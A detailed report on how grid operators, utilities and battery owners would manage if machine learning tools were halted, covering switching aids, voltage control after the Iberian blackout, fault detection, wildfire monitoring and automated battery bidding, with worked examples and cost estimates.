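The program completed 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test. In a separate set of 764 weeks it completed 706, compared with 152 for doing nothing and 70 for a standard redispatch optimiser on its own. It made 99 per cent of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds.

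They also tried adding trained models. A model that suggested extra actions gave no detectable improvement, one that ranked actions only matched the hand-written ranking, and one that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. This is good evidence that a conventional program can handle the task quickly, though other trained models might still do better.

Part of the program's success came from exploiting a rule in the simulation. The simulated attacker could not start an attack in a region where one of its target lines was already out of service, so the program kept one target line in each region disconnected. Without this trick, it completed 679 of the 764 weeks, still far more than doing nothing. On a real grid, disconnecting those lines would not stop a storm from damaging others in the same region, and it would leave the grid weaker.

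### Switching tools in control rooms

People still make the decisions in real control rooms. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has a tool called GridOptions that recommends switching actions for the next day (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, *GridOptions Tool*). *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* describes it as one of the first AI-based decision aids in a transmission control room and says that such tools still only give context and recommendations. According to INL's *Transmission Topology Optimization*, the US Department of Energy also favours having software offer switching options and staff choose among them.

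Elia's switching tool, ToOp, may not contain a trained model. Elia Group says it searches for useful actions with an optimiser and a fast, simplified power-flow calculation, checks the results with a full calculation and proposes them to operators. If ToOp has no trained parts, it could keep running through most halts, and the same is true of GridOptions.

Machine learning is still uncommon in these tools. NESO found switching software partly developed and in operation at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States. Only a handful were starting to use machine learning, and the software was used only in test environments or for limited control-room support. No tool could accurately handle heat limits, voltage and stability together at scale.

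An operator that lost a learned tool could go back to arrangements its engineers already know. *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control*, a study based on TenneT's data, uses two very simple expert strategies as baselines. One changes the connections at a single substation and the other takes one line out of service, and both keep the change all day. An operator could prepare a larger library of arrangements by saving every recommendation that staff approved, with the date, the flows and the reason for it. Staff would still need to test each arrangement against current conditions before using it.

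They would also need to know which unusual switch arrangements were in place when the tool stopped, because the switches would stay as they were. A substation that staff divided to relieve an evening overload might cause a different overload the next morning if nobody changes it back.

Without recommendations, staff would study fewer options in the time available. Faster conventional software can partly make up for this. In April 2026, TenneT introduced a platform called ReFlow that runs its standard security studies at least ten times faster than before, according to IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026). ReFlow uses PowSyBl, an open-source framework for simulating grids, so a large speedup doesn't necessarily require a trained model.

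### Voltage and the Iberian blackout

A switching action that relieves one line can cause voltage problems elsewhere. Voltage rises where equipment supplies reactive power and falls where equipment absorbs it. A lightly loaded high-voltage line supplies reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when flows fall. Operators counter this with generators, adjustable transformers and shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power.

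Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 after this kind of voltage rise. Power had been swinging back and forth across the European grid, and operators damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. This worked, but it left the lines more lightly loaded and pushed voltage up. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the sequence that followed:

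| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Many of the plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage further and made other plants disconnect to avoid damage. Automatic systems cut off customers as designed, but they were meant for a shortage of power. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that they could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

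Only 22 seconds passed between the disconnection near Granada and the loss of step. Spain was using about 58 per cent of its shunt reactor capacity at 12:32, and staff had no time to connect the rest by hand. They had also asked for another conventional plant to help control voltage, but the fastest one available needed about 90 minutes to warm up, according to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025).

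ENTSO-E did not list machine learning among the causes. Wind and solar plants followed a fixed rule that tied their reactive power to their output, regardless of voltage. Some conventional plants gave less voltage support than the rules required, and some protection equipment disconnected plants too early. The panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors, which needs no trained model because a simple controller can connect a reactor whenever voltage has stayed above a threshold for a few seconds. The controller's settings still matter. Janusz Bialek, in slides for Cambridge's energy policy research group, EPRG (2026), points out that adjustable transformers responded slowly because engineers build in delays to avoid unnecessary operation.

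The blackout implies that if a trained model controlled voltage in a closed loop, staff could not take over by hand in an emergency. An automatic conventional controller would therefore have to be installed and ready before the model was switched off.

### When higher costs become a reliability problem

For most grids, reverting to conventional congestion management would mainly cost money. In Britain, paying Scottish wind farms to reduce their output and replacing that output cost an average of about £26 million a week in 2025. If halting machine learning raised this cost by a tenth, it would add about £2.6 million a week. This illustrative figure is probably too high, because few operators rely on trained models for switching and operators can keep most of the gain from dynamic ratings without them.

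The cost rises when demand is high, as the three-plant example shows:

| Limit on A's line | Cost per hour at 300 MW of demand | Cost per hour at 400 MW | Highest demand the plants can meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW or more | $7,500 | $13,250 | 450 MW |
| 180 MW (dynamic) | $7,800 | $14,450 | 430 MW |
| 150 MW (fixed) | $8,250 | $16,250 | 400 MW |

At 300 megawatts, falling back from the dynamic limit to the fixed one costs $450 an hour. At 400 megawatts it costs $1,800 an hour, because expensive plant C has to replace the power that A can't deliver. At 410 megawatts the fixed limit leaves customers 10 megawatts short, although A still has 50 megawatts of unused capacity.

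Congestion therefore threatens reliability when no available plant on the customers' side of the bottleneck can replace the blocked power, even if the grid has plenty of reserve elsewhere. This is more likely when a storm or maintenance has taken other lines out of service, or where new customers connected on the assumption of higher line limits. A plant that needs several hours to start also cannot help if a poor forecast leaves operators only an hour's warning of an overload.

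An operator in this position can use the heat formula and a wind reading from near the line to check whether the fixed limit is too cautious for the current weather. Many lines can also exceed their normal limit for a few minutes, which gives staff time to switch or redispatch. If neither is enough, the operator has to cut off some customers near the bottleneck, because an overloaded line that trips will push its power onto neighbouring lines and may overload them too.

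## Detecting faults and maintaining equipment without machine learning

When a line trips, a protective relay has usually detected a fault on it, such as a short circuit through a fallen tree. Crews then have to find the damage, and the utility may look for similar weak points elsewhere. People in the industry call all of this work fault detection, but an AI halt would affect each part of it differently:

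| Job | Time available | Method without machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a faulty line | A fraction of a second | Relays with fixed settings |
| Locating the fault and restoring power | Minutes to hours | Distance formulas, automatic switches, customer calls and patrols |
| Finding equipment that is about to fail | Weeks to years | Scheduled inspections and laboratory tests |

### Disconnecting a fault

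Many high-voltage lines have distance relays, which measure the voltage $V$ and current $I$ at one end of the line. Dividing one by the other gives the impedance, which has two parts, resistance $R$ and reactance $X$. Reactance comes mainly from the line's magnetic field and grows with the length of wire between the relay and the fault, so it indicates how far away the fault is. PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report by a committee of protection engineers, gives conventional settings for a 6-kilometre line in Colombia. In simplified form, the rule is

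$$\frac{V}{I} = R + jX,\qquad \text{trip at once if } 0 < X < 2.23 \text{ and } |R| < 63.7$$

with both limits in ohms. The whole line has a reactance of about 2.6 ohms, so a fault halfway along gives 1.3 and the relay trips. A fault at the far end gives 2.6. The relay waits briefly in that case, because the fault may be on the next line, where another relay should clear it. The limit on resistance stops the relay from mistaking heavy demand for a fault, since even at full load the customers' demand gives about 148 ohms.

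An AI halt would not affect this rule, but the relay could still fail if its settings were wrong. The relay in Colombia did not trip during a local blackout, and its readings did not match the line length in the engineers' study. The engineers later found better settings with an optimisation program that searches by trial and error and needs no training data. The new settings scored 50 per cent on a performance test, compared with 28 per cent for the conventional settings.

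PSRC also describes a trained model inside a commercial relay, though it helps with reconnecting a line, not with deciding when to trip it. After lightning strikes one of a line's three wires, relays can disconnect that wire alone and reconnect it, typically within a second. The two live wires sometimes keep a weak arc burning at the fault, and reconnecting too early makes the whole line trip. A small neural network uses the voltage to detect whether the arc has gone out. In one recorded case, this could have cut the wait before reconnection from 1.2 seconds to 0.5.

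The relay combines the neural network's output with the results of conventional tests, so the manufacturer could give that output zero weight, or the utility could return to a fixed wait. Either change might require visiting thousands of relays and temporarily taking each one out of service. A regulator could reasonably exempt such a small model from a halt of a few weeks, because the visits might create more risk than they removed.

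Research on trained relays is far ahead of their use. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025) examined 119 studies from 2020 to 2024. Many models were very accurate on simulated faults, but few researchers had tested theirs under real conditions. Examples of real faults are scarce. State Grid in China had about 2,000 faults on 620,000 kilometres of high-voltage line, which PSRC calculates as one fault a year for every 310 kilometres. The committee also estimates that a model with a 99.9 per cent success rate could still cause dozens of errors a day across a major grid.

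Conventional relays make mistakes too. PSRC cites a survey of four utilities in which yearly misoperation rates on 345-kilovolt equipment ranged from 9.5 to 52.6 per cent. Researchers have built a model that flags doubtful trips for engineers to investigate. Without such a model, engineers might take longer to correct a bad setting, but the relays would keep working as before.

### Finding the fault and restoring power

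The relay's measurement also gives a first estimate of where the fault is:

$$d = \frac{X}{x}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the fault and $x$ is the line's reactance per kilometre. On the Colombian line, $x$ is about 0.43 ohms, so a reading of 1.3 ohms puts the fault 3 kilometres away. Current flowing in from the other end of the line can distort this estimate. With synchronised clocks at both ends, engineers can instead time the electrical surge that the fault sends out in both directions:

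$$d = \frac{L + v\,(t_1 - t_2)}{2}$$

$L$ is the length of the line, $v$ is the speed of the surge, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are its arrival times at the near and far ends. If a surge travels 0.3 kilometres per microsecond and reaches the near end of a 100-kilometre line 200 microseconds before the far end, the fault is 20 kilometres from the near end.

These formulas are less useful on local networks, where lines branch and several places may be 3 kilometres from the substation. Utilities narrow the search with customer calls and a map of the network. If the calls come from customers on three transformers and one fuse protects all three, that fuse has probably blown. A crew then drives or walks along the line.

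Automatic switches can restore most customers before the crew arrives. Suppose a local line serves 2,000 customers in four equal sections, and a tree brings down a wire in the second:

1. The circuit breaker at the substation opens, and all 2,000 customers lose power. It closes again after a short pause in case the fault was temporary, finds that it was not, and reopens.
2. The switch before the second section has carried the fault current and the switch after it has not, so the fault must lie between them. Both switches open.
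3. The breaker closes to restore the first section. Another switch connects the last two sections to a neighbouring line, if that line has enough spare capacity.

Fixed rules are enough for all of this. About 1,500 customers get their power back within a minute or so, and 500 wait for the repair.

In Shenzhen, China Southern Power Grid tested an AI system that does similar switching at a 110-kilovolt substation. According to China Daily (2025), it restored power 17 seconds after a simulated fault, 95 per cent faster than manual operation, which implies that people would take just under six minutes. The advantage would be smaller over a fixed automatic rule, which can also connect a backup supply within seconds of the main one failing. The utility should keep such a rule installed, because otherwise it would have to switch manually if the AI system were halted.

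Trained models can help crews find the damage within a section. Southern California Edison, a large utility, built a tool called AWARE that combines machine learning with physical models to look for patterns in voltage and current. In a pilot, AWARE located problems to the immediate vicinity 80 per cent of the time when it had smart-meter data, according to T&D World's *SCE Accelerates Fault Detection with the Power of AI*. That figure measures accuracy rather than time saved. The tool is advisory, and engineers monitor it and pass its findings to crews.

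If crews in the example needed 40 more minutes to find the broken wire without a learned tool, the 500 waiting customers would lose 20,000 customer-minutes of supply. If the automatic switches also stopped working and the other 1,500 customers waited an hour for someone to operate the switches by hand, they would lose another 90,000. Working switches are therefore much more important than the learned location tool.

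Stewart and colleagues similarly think that a utility that lost its fault-location tool could probably do the work by hand, but that losing its whole outage management system would lengthen outages. This system collects calls and meter alarms, matches them to the network map and tracks crews. Most of it can be ordinary database software, so the utility should make sure it can switch off any trained component separately. Mistakes in locating a fault can be expensive whether the tool or a person makes them, because a crew looking for a damaged underground cable may dig in the wrong place.

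Storms make all of this harder. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that a major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of control-room alarms. Some utilities, including PG&E in northern California, use trained models to predict where an approaching storm will cause outages, so that they can position crews nearby. Without a model, staff could look up the damage from past storms with similar winds and send crews to the same districts. This would work least well in an unusual storm or where the utility had since rebuilt its lines.

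### Finding equipment before it fails

Southern California Edison says it uses algorithms to find transformers that lightning or heavy use has damaged. A simple rule could find some of them from smart-meter readings, without a trained model. Damage inside a transformer often changes its voltage, so the readings are too high or too low at every home it serves. If homes on one transformer average 254 volts while those on neighbouring transformers average 240, an engineer should send someone to inspect the first transformer.

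Laboratories test the insulating oil from large transformers. Overheating and sparks break the oil down into gases, and acetylene suggests an electric arc. Technicians compare the amount of each gas with fixed limits and earlier samples. T&D World's *How AI Is Reinventing the Grid, One Algorithm at a Time* (2025) reports that utilities are also piloting sensors that continuously measure gas, heat and sound and pass the readings to a trained model. If the model stopped working, the sensors could still raise an alarm at a fixed limit, though they might give less warning.

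In a pilot at FirstEnergy, a US utility, trained models were about ten times faster than the previous method at searching photographs for plants growing too close to equipment, according to T&D World. If a drone survey produced 100,000 photographs and each took 30 seconds to check, one person would need about 830 hours, or 21 working weeks. A utility could share this work among its staff for one survey, but it would struggle if it had expanded its surveys because a model could check the photographs quickly.

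The other fallback is to inspect lines on a fixed schedule. A utility with 40,000 kilometres of line and a four-year cycle has to inspect 10,000 kilometres a year. If it had been using a model to pick the riskiest lines and inspecting only 5,000 kilometres a year, returning to the fixed schedule would double the work. Hiring and training enough inspectors could take months. In the meantime, the utility could start with the lines it had gone longest without inspecting. Checks for encroaching trees can usually wait a while, because a tree growing a metre a year takes three years to reach a wire 3 metres away.

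T&D World reports that Duke Energy, another US utility, cut downtime by more than 30 per cent with a model that monitors the gas turbines in its power plants. A turbine that is down for ten days a year with the model might be down for about 14 without it. Duke could go back to servicing turbines after a set number of running hours, but unexpected breakdowns would use up reserve capacity that operators would already need to cover less accurate forecasts.

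Two utilities have published figures for the outages they avoided. Entergy Louisiana's system finds transformers that are close to failure and reroutes power around problems. Stewart and colleagues report that it has prevented 536 outages and saved more than 48,000 outage minutes, or about 90 minutes per outage. The total includes outages avoided both by replacing transformers early and by rerouting power automatically. A system using fixed rules could still do some of the rerouting if machine learning were halted.

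PG&E reports a larger figure for its Continuous Monitoring Center, which avoided 12 million minutes of unplanned customer outages in tests in 2025, according to the local newspaper Los Gatan. The center uses trained models to scan data from about 5.5 million smart meters, and a team reviews each warning and decides whether to send a crew. Averaged over those meters, the avoided time is about two minutes per customer in a year, or ten seconds in a four-week halt. Most customers would notice nothing, but a few would have an outage of several hours that PG&E could have prevented.

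### Fallen wires and wildfires

The same tests intercepted 17 potential ignitions in areas with high fire risk, or about one every three weeks. In one case, a crew replaced a failing transformer that PG&E estimated could have started a 17-acre wildfire and caused up to $1.4 million in damage. Not every potential ignition becomes a fire, and few fires become disasters. But the 17 were probably not spread evenly through the year, so halting the tests during the dry season could leave several undetected when they are most dangerous.

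A live wire on the ground is especially hard to detect. Dry soil and asphalt conduct poorly, so the wire may draw only 10 amperes on a line that normally carries 300. An ordinary overcurrent relay set to trip at 600 amperes cannot distinguish this fault from a small rise in demand. The wire can therefore stay live, and it may electrocute someone or set fire to grass. Stewart and colleagues note that fallen lines must be detected without delay.

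Engineers have tried neural networks on this problem for decades. PSRC describes a 1991 project at New York State Electric & Gas in which researchers trained one on more than 300 sets of data from real lines. In one test, the network could recognise a wire that had fallen on ice only after the researchers gave it the current's rate of change as well as the current itself.

More recently, Southern California Edison has used an application called MADEC to search data from more than 5 million smart meters for signs of live fallen wires. The utility says the algorithm learns from new data. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is using five years of the utility's field data to validate another tool, which detects electrical arcs.

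A simpler meter alarm could replace part of MADEC. When one wire of a three-phase line breaks, homes beyond the break may receive an abnormally low voltage instead of none. A fixed rule could raise an alarm whenever several neighbouring meters report such a voltage at once. It would probably give more false alarms than a trained model and miss broken wires near the end of a line, where there are few meters. Edison could measure both problems by running the rule on past data before a halt.

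Utilities can also make relays more sensitive on dry, windy days by lowering the current at which they trip, removing the delay and preventing automatic reclosing. This disconnects many faults before they release enough energy to start a fire. However, it causes more outages, and the relay still misses a 10-ampere fault if its trip setting has to stay above normal demand. Suppose a tree branch touches a side line that serves 100 of a circuit's 2,000 customers. Normally a fuse on the side line would blow and only those 100 would lose power. With the sensitive setting, the relay may trip before the fuse blows and cut off all 2,000. If a crew then needs three hours to patrol the line, the loss is 360,000 customer-minutes instead of 18,000.

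When fire danger is highest, the safest fallback is to switch lines off before anything breaks. Utilities can base this decision on wind speed, humidity and the dryness of plants, using a physical weather forecast. One such operation cut off 363,196 customers in eight counties between 2 and 17 January 2025, according to Southern California Edison (2025). If each customer lost power for only one day, that would be about 520 million customer-minutes, more than 40 times what PG&E's monitoring saved in a year. Shutoffs can also be dangerous because they stop home medical equipment and some water pumps.

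Some California utilities already shut off power in extreme weather. In an AI halt, they would probably have to do so at lower wind speeds, because they would be less likely to detect a failing transformer or a fallen wire. They should choose these lower wind-speed limits in advance and estimate how many more days of outages they would cause.

Detecting a fire early gives firefighters more time. PG&E uses trained models to scan images from more than 650 cameras for smoke, according to T&D World. If machine learning were halted, the cameras would still work, but people would have to watch the images. If one person could follow 20 screens, PG&E would need 33 people at a time, or roughly 150 to cover every hour of the week. It could manage with fewer by watching only the districts with dangerous weather, and it could send lookouts to hills that the cameras cannot see. People get tired and would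 miss some smoke, particularly at night, so this fallback is weaker than those for ordinary outages.

### Rating the loss

Stewart and colleagues rated the consequences of not using AI for several functions. Their ratings are qualitative judgements about utilities that never adopt AI on an increasingly complex grid. A halt is different because a utility that had adopted AI might have since dismissed its inspectors or retired its older software. The last column shows their ratings adjusted for a halt of a few weeks, based on the evidence above.

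| Function | Rating by Stewart and colleagues | Likely consequence of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Fault detection | High | Very low for relays, moderate for locating faults, high for fallen wires in areas prone to wildfire |
| Outage management | Moderate | Moderate in a storm; higher if the whole system stops |
| Autonomous grid control | Moderate | Low while people or fixed rules still make most decisions |
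| Predictive maintenance | Low | Low at first, but higher in the fire season and after months |

The high rating for fault detection covers several kinds of work. Stewart and colleagues justify it by citing slower restoration, manual methods that may not cope with widespread damage, and late detection of fallen lines. The last reason is the strongest, but it applies mainly where a fallen wire is likely to start a fire. A utility in a wet, mild region could reasonably rate the loss of machine learning as moderate.

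Their low rating for predictive maintenance is harder to defend in California. They say that undetected wear could lead to "catastrophic failures", and PG&E used the same kind of early warning to intercept 17 ignitions. The low rating seems right for a short halt at a utility whose failing transformers cause outages but rarely fires.

### How the harm builds up

On an ordinary first day without machine learning, customers would probably notice no difference. Relays would clear faults as usual, automatic switches would restore power to most customers, and crews would take somewhat longer to find a few broken wires. The first large storm would be harder to handle, because hundreds of small delays would add up and crews might start in the wrong places.

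Equipment failures would increase only after a delay. Suppose a model normally detects a failing transformer three weeks before it breaks down. Most transformers that would fail in the first three weeks of a halt are already on the utility's list, and crews can still replace them. After that, transformers would start failing without warning. If the utility normally prevents 20 failures a week, a six-week halt would cause about 60 extra failures, all in its second half. Missed inspections of trees and large transformers could take months or years to cause outages.

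Wildfire risk is an exception to this pattern, because a wire can fall in a dry wind on the first afternoon without the models. Before switching off its models, a utility should save every open warning with its location and date, and repair the equipment in fire-prone districts first. If the halt begins during dangerous weather, the utility should have the sensitive relay settings and people watching the cameras in place before the models stop.

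## Machine learning that grid operators do not control

Grid operators and utilities run, or at least chose, most of the models described so far. An AI halt would also stop models at other companies whose decisions a control room depends on, such as battery owners, electricity traders and firms that manage home car chargers. These companies also include forecast suppliers, such as the one whose faulty update set Australian plants' forecasts to zero. Grid batteries matter most because they are large, can switch from charging to discharging almost instantly, and usually rely on software to decide when to switch.

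### How software bids for a battery

Texas has 15,712 megawatts of batteries in operation, and they sometimes supply a tenth of the state's power, according to a trade association's slides, *Understanding Battery Energy Storage Systems* (Stover, 2026). Australia's fleet is also growing quickly. It added 4.4 gigawatts in about a year, Energy-Storage.news reports in *Australia’s battery storage fleet triples daily load-shifting as 4.4GW comes online*.

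The owner of a gas plant can base an offer on the price of gas. A battery burns no fuel, so the main cost of selling a megawatt-hour now is losing the chance to sell it for more later. The owner therefore needs a price forecast for the rest of the day. Bidding software passes that forecast to a solver, which looks for the most profitable plan. In simplified form, the problem is

$$\max_{c,d}\ \sum_t \hat{\pi}_t\,(d_t-c_t)\,h\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_{t+1}=E_t+(\eta c_t-d_t)\,h,\qquad 0\le E_t\le E^{max}$$

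where $\hat{\pi}_t$ is the forecast price, $c_t$ and $d_t$ are the power the battery takes in and puts out, and $h$ is the length of each period in hours. $E_t$ is the energy in store, $E^{max}$ is the most the battery can hold, and $\eta$ is the share of the energy that survives storage. The battery's maximum power adds further limits.

Suppose a battery can deliver 100 megawatts for two hours and $\eta$ is 0.85. If the forecast price is $20 per megawatt-hour at midday and $150 in the evening, the battery buys 235 megawatt-hours for about $4,700 and sells 200 for $30,000. Charging is profitable at any price below 0.85 × 150, or $127.50. If the evening price turns out to be $60, that threshold drops to $51, and a battery that charged at $100 loses money.

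Bidding systems use machine learning mostly to forecast prices. Fluence, a battery company, sells one called Mosaic. Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) explains that trained models forecast prices, and an optimiser then plans within the trader's preferences, the market's rules and the battery's physical limits. Mosaic reads the battery's condition from live signals and, when necessary, updates the market operator every five minutes on how much power will be available in each remaining period of the schedule.

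This software could keep running during a halt of trained models if the vendor had built a way to switch the forecast source. The vendor could replace the learned forecast with average prices from recent days or with the market operator's forecast. AEMO publishes forecast prices every five minutes for at least the next hour and every half hour for the rest of the trading day, according to its *Spot Market Operations Timetable* (2025). AEMO's forecasts would be less reliable than usual, because they depend partly on bids from other batteries that had also just lost their learned forecasts, but the solver would still produce a usable plan.

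### How much capacity depends on it

In Australia, nearly all large batteries use bidding software. WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms*, by an employee of an energy retailer, says that every large battery in the country's main market uses some kind of platform. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) takes a similar view based on the bids themselves, and says that automated bidding accounts for the "vast majority" of revised bids from batteries and renewable plants. That is a share of bids rather than megawatts, so batteries that revise their bids most often count the most.

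It is much less clear how much of this capacity needs a trained model. The AER defines automated bidding as an algorithm that follows preset rules, and such an algorithm would keep working through most halts. In a consultation paper, the AER (2026) distinguishes automated bidding from AI and reports only "some level of complex AI utilisation" in existing products, though it expects AI use to grow.

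In Texas, it is hard to find out even who handles the bidding for batteries. Energy-Storage.news' *ERCOT revenues for battery storage more concentrated, volatile* quotes an industry source who thinks owners run most batteries in-house but adds that this information isn't necessarily public. Some owners use AI products. Energy-Storage.news' *Texas* reports that Ascend Analytics sells one that bids based on AI forecasts of market conditions.

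### When the offers stop changing

If bidding software stopped without a replacement, the market's rules on missing offers would decide what the batteries did. Texas and Australia have very different rules:

| | Texas | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Offer used if the owner sends none | Charge only below −$250 per megawatt-hour; discharge only at the price cap | The last valid bid |
| Likely behaviour | Idle at ordinary prices | Repeats an earlier day's pattern |
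| Main danger | Batteries do not recharge | The bid promises power from an empty battery |

Under the Texas rule, set out in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), when an online battery has no valid offer, ERCOT notifies the company that represents the battery and creates an offer for it. The price cap in that offer is $2,000 per megawatt-hour, according to HEN's *NPRR Comments* (2025).

This rule would probably protect the grid on the first evening. Suppose other plants can supply 70,000 megawatts and net load peaks at 74,000. The dispatch program would use all the other plants first, the price would rise to the cap, and the batteries would supply the missing 4,000. Customers would pay a lot for those hours but would have power. Supplying that much for two hours would use up 8,000 megawatt-hours of the batteries' charge. The next day they would recharge only if somebody paid them at least $250 per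 megawatt-hour, which rarely happens. If the second evening was like the first, the region could be 4,000 megawatts short.

ERCOT treats reserve similarly. It creates reserve offers for batteries qualified to provide it. The minimum price for these offers is tied to the value of reserve when ERCOT has only 95 per cent of the amount it planned, or is just under $2,000 if that is lower. Batteries with enough charge could still provide reserve when cheaper offers ran short.

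Owners can avoid the default by sending a fixed schedule instead of a price curve. If the schedule lists −50 megawatts at noon, ERCOT's program treats that as an offer to charge at 50 megawatts at almost any price. An owner could schedule the battery to charge around midday and discharge after sunset. This would earn less than an optimised plan, but the battery would be full by evening, and the owner could prepare the schedule in a few minutes with a spreadsheet.

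In Australia, the old bids would last longer. Bidding for each trading day closes at 12:30 p.m. the day before, and the trading day runs from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. If bidding software stopped at 3 p.m. on a Monday, the latest bids for Monday and Tuesday would stand, and on Wednesday the last valid bid would start to repeat.

The effect would depend on what that bid contained. Modo Energy's *Rebidding in the NEM* (2025) explains that batteries divide their capacity among ten price bands. Modo Energy later sorted the fleet into four bidding strategies. About 2.3 of the 3.3 gigawatts of batteries that started up in 2025 offered large volumes below A$300 per megawatt-hour. If their bids were frozen, those batteries would probably keep discharging on most evenings. A battery that offered nearly all its capacity close to the price cap would mostly stay idle.

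A frozen bid also fixes the amount of power a battery offers, even if the battery can no longer supply it. Suppose a two-hour battery has offered 100 megawatts from 18:00 to 20:00, but a price spike at 16:00 makes it discharge fully before then. Its software would normally cut the evening offer to zero. Without that update, AEMO could still schedule 100 megawatts from the empty battery, and 20 such batteries would leave a gap of 2,000 megawatts. The Texas dispatch program accounts for each battery's state of charge, so this error should not occur there while the readings are correct. Australian owners would need to telephone or send a manual update whenever a battery was nearly empty.

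### Bidding by hand

Modo Energy counted about 30,000 energy bids a day in Australia's main market in 2025, up from 5,000 in 2021, mostly because automated bidders revise their offers hundreds of times a day. People could not match that rate, about 21 bids a minute, but they might not need to. Modo Energy also found that batteries that revised their bids more often did not earn a larger share of the available revenue. Accurate forecasts mattered more, as did late changes that moved capacity into a cheaper price band so that the battery would run.

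Fluence, which sells bidding automation, considers it "near impossible" to bid a battery efficiently and within the rules without some automation. But evidence in its own submission suggests that bidding by hand could work for a while. Its Mosaic software lets traders set the price, volume and availability themselves. On several days of very high prices in June 2025, traders guided many batteries closely, and bids for many units changed less often than usual.

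Staffing is a more serious limit. If a trader spent five minutes on each battery once an hour, one person could manage 12 batteries, but covering that job day and night would take at least five people. One Texas battery operator in a Modo Energy case study has two people on its trading desk and six control-room operators. Newer owners may also have less experience. Companies with no earlier batteries in Texas built 52 per cent of the capacity added there in 2025, according to Modo Energy, while ENGIE alone owned 20 per cent of the fleet, or 2.8 gigawatts. A plan that ENGIE prepared in advance would therefore cover a fifth of the fleet, but a mistake in it would affect all of those batteries.

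Some owners could not simply take over the bidding. GridBeyond supplies the forecasts, the AI optimisation and the scheduling service for 29.7 megawatts of Texas batteries, according to SmartestEnergy's *GridBeyond launches commercial optimization of 29.7 MW battery portfolio in ERCOT* (2026). If GridBeyond shut down all three, the owner would lose both the software that generates its offers and the service that sends them. An order that stopped only the trained models should leave the scheduling service running.

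Battery owners would bear much of the cost of bidding by hand. Large Australian batteries earned an average of A$150,000 per megawatt in 2024, according to WattClarity, or about A$290,000 a week for a 100-megawatt battery. If bidding by hand halved that, the owner would lose about A$145,000 a week, which is more than enough to justify hiring temporary traders.

### Power plants and traders

Other power plants need less help. In Texas, if a wind or solar plant sends no offer, ERCOT assumes the plant will sell all but its last megawatt at almost any price, so the plant keeps running. A gas plant's offer follows its fuel cost. If the plant burns 7 million British thermal units per megawatt-hour and gas costs $3 per million, the fuel costs $21 per megawatt-hour, and an offer based on that figure can stay the same for days.

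Owners may also use learned price forecasts to decide whether a slow plant is worth starting. A worse forecast could lead them to leave the plant off when the grid needs it. The operator would see this in the plant's schedule and could order the plant to start. The AEMC, the rule-maker for Australia's market, says commodity traders use AI extensively. Losing AI could make prices less accurate and contracts more expensive, but a trader's contract does not by itself change how much power flows.

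### Home batteries and car chargers

An aggregator is a company that controls many small devices together, usually over the internet. It might charge 60,000 cars overnight at the cheapest times, or discharge home batteries when prices are high. Each device is too small to matter to a control room, but the danger is that thousands of them could change their behaviour at the same moment.

Devices are designed to behave differently when they receive no instructions. Some chargers store a timetable and follow it using their own clock. Others need a start signal from a cloud service, and if they lose contact they may wait, repeat the last instruction or start charging at once. Halting trained models would not necessarily break that contact, because the aggregator could send a fixed timetable through the service. But an order closing commercial data centres could cut off the service itself.

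Suppose the 60,000 cars are plugged in at 18:00, and each needs two hours of charging at 7 kilowatts. If the charging were spread evenly over eight hours, the cars would draw 105 megawatts. The table shows what they would draw under different defaults.

| What the chargers do | Highest demand |
|---|---|
| Start at random times over six hours | 140 MW |
| Start at once | 420 MW |
| Follow a stored timetable that starts at midnight | 420 MW |
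| Wait for instructions | 0 MW, and the cars are not charged by morning |

A stored timetable is therefore safe only if the start times differ. Starting immediately would be worse than starting at midnight, because it would add 315 megawatts to the even schedule when demand is often near its peak.

Home batteries could cause a similar change by reducing their output. If an aggregator normally discharges 100,000 of them at 5 kilowatts each, they supply 500 megawatts. If they fall back to covering only their own homes, at about 1 kilowatt each, other sources have to supply the missing 400 megawatts. A system operator with adequate reserve could cover either change today, but the number of devices is growing. WattClarity suggests that Australia could easily have 60 gigawatts of small batteries, including those in cars, by 2050. An aggregator with 2 per cent of that capacity would control 1,200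 megawatts, about as much as a large power plant.

These devices already affect forecasts. EcoGeneration's *AER sharpens regulatory settings ahead of 2026* reports that homes and factories that respond to prices without a schedule increasingly shape demand. Australia had planned to let aggregators bid their devices into the market and follow dispatch instructions from May 2027, which would have made the devices visible to AEMO. AEMO has since proposed pausing the plan, and the AER has postponed the related changes to its bidding guideline. Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage investment at stake as Australia’s AEMC consults* reports that AEMO is still working on a way to see these resources.

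Bidding would not give AEMO full control either. A home's meter measures the refrigerator and the battery together, so an aggregator has to include the home's whole demand in its bid, even though the aggregator can change only part of that demand. In a shortage, AEMO's program might assign a group of homes less power than their refrigerators and lights need.

### What to ask of other companies

An inventory of control-room software would miss nearly all of this machine learning. Control-room staff can see a battery's offer, its power reading and perhaps its state of charge, but none of these shows whether a trained model chose the offer. The AER suggested adding the letters "AB" to the stated reason for any bid that an automated bidder had revised. Fluence objected that many companies would add the label to every bid, since people and software usually produce bids together. The label also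 wouldn't show whether the software used machine learning. For planning a halt, it would be more useful to know how many megawatts each vendor's software controls and what that software does without its trained models.

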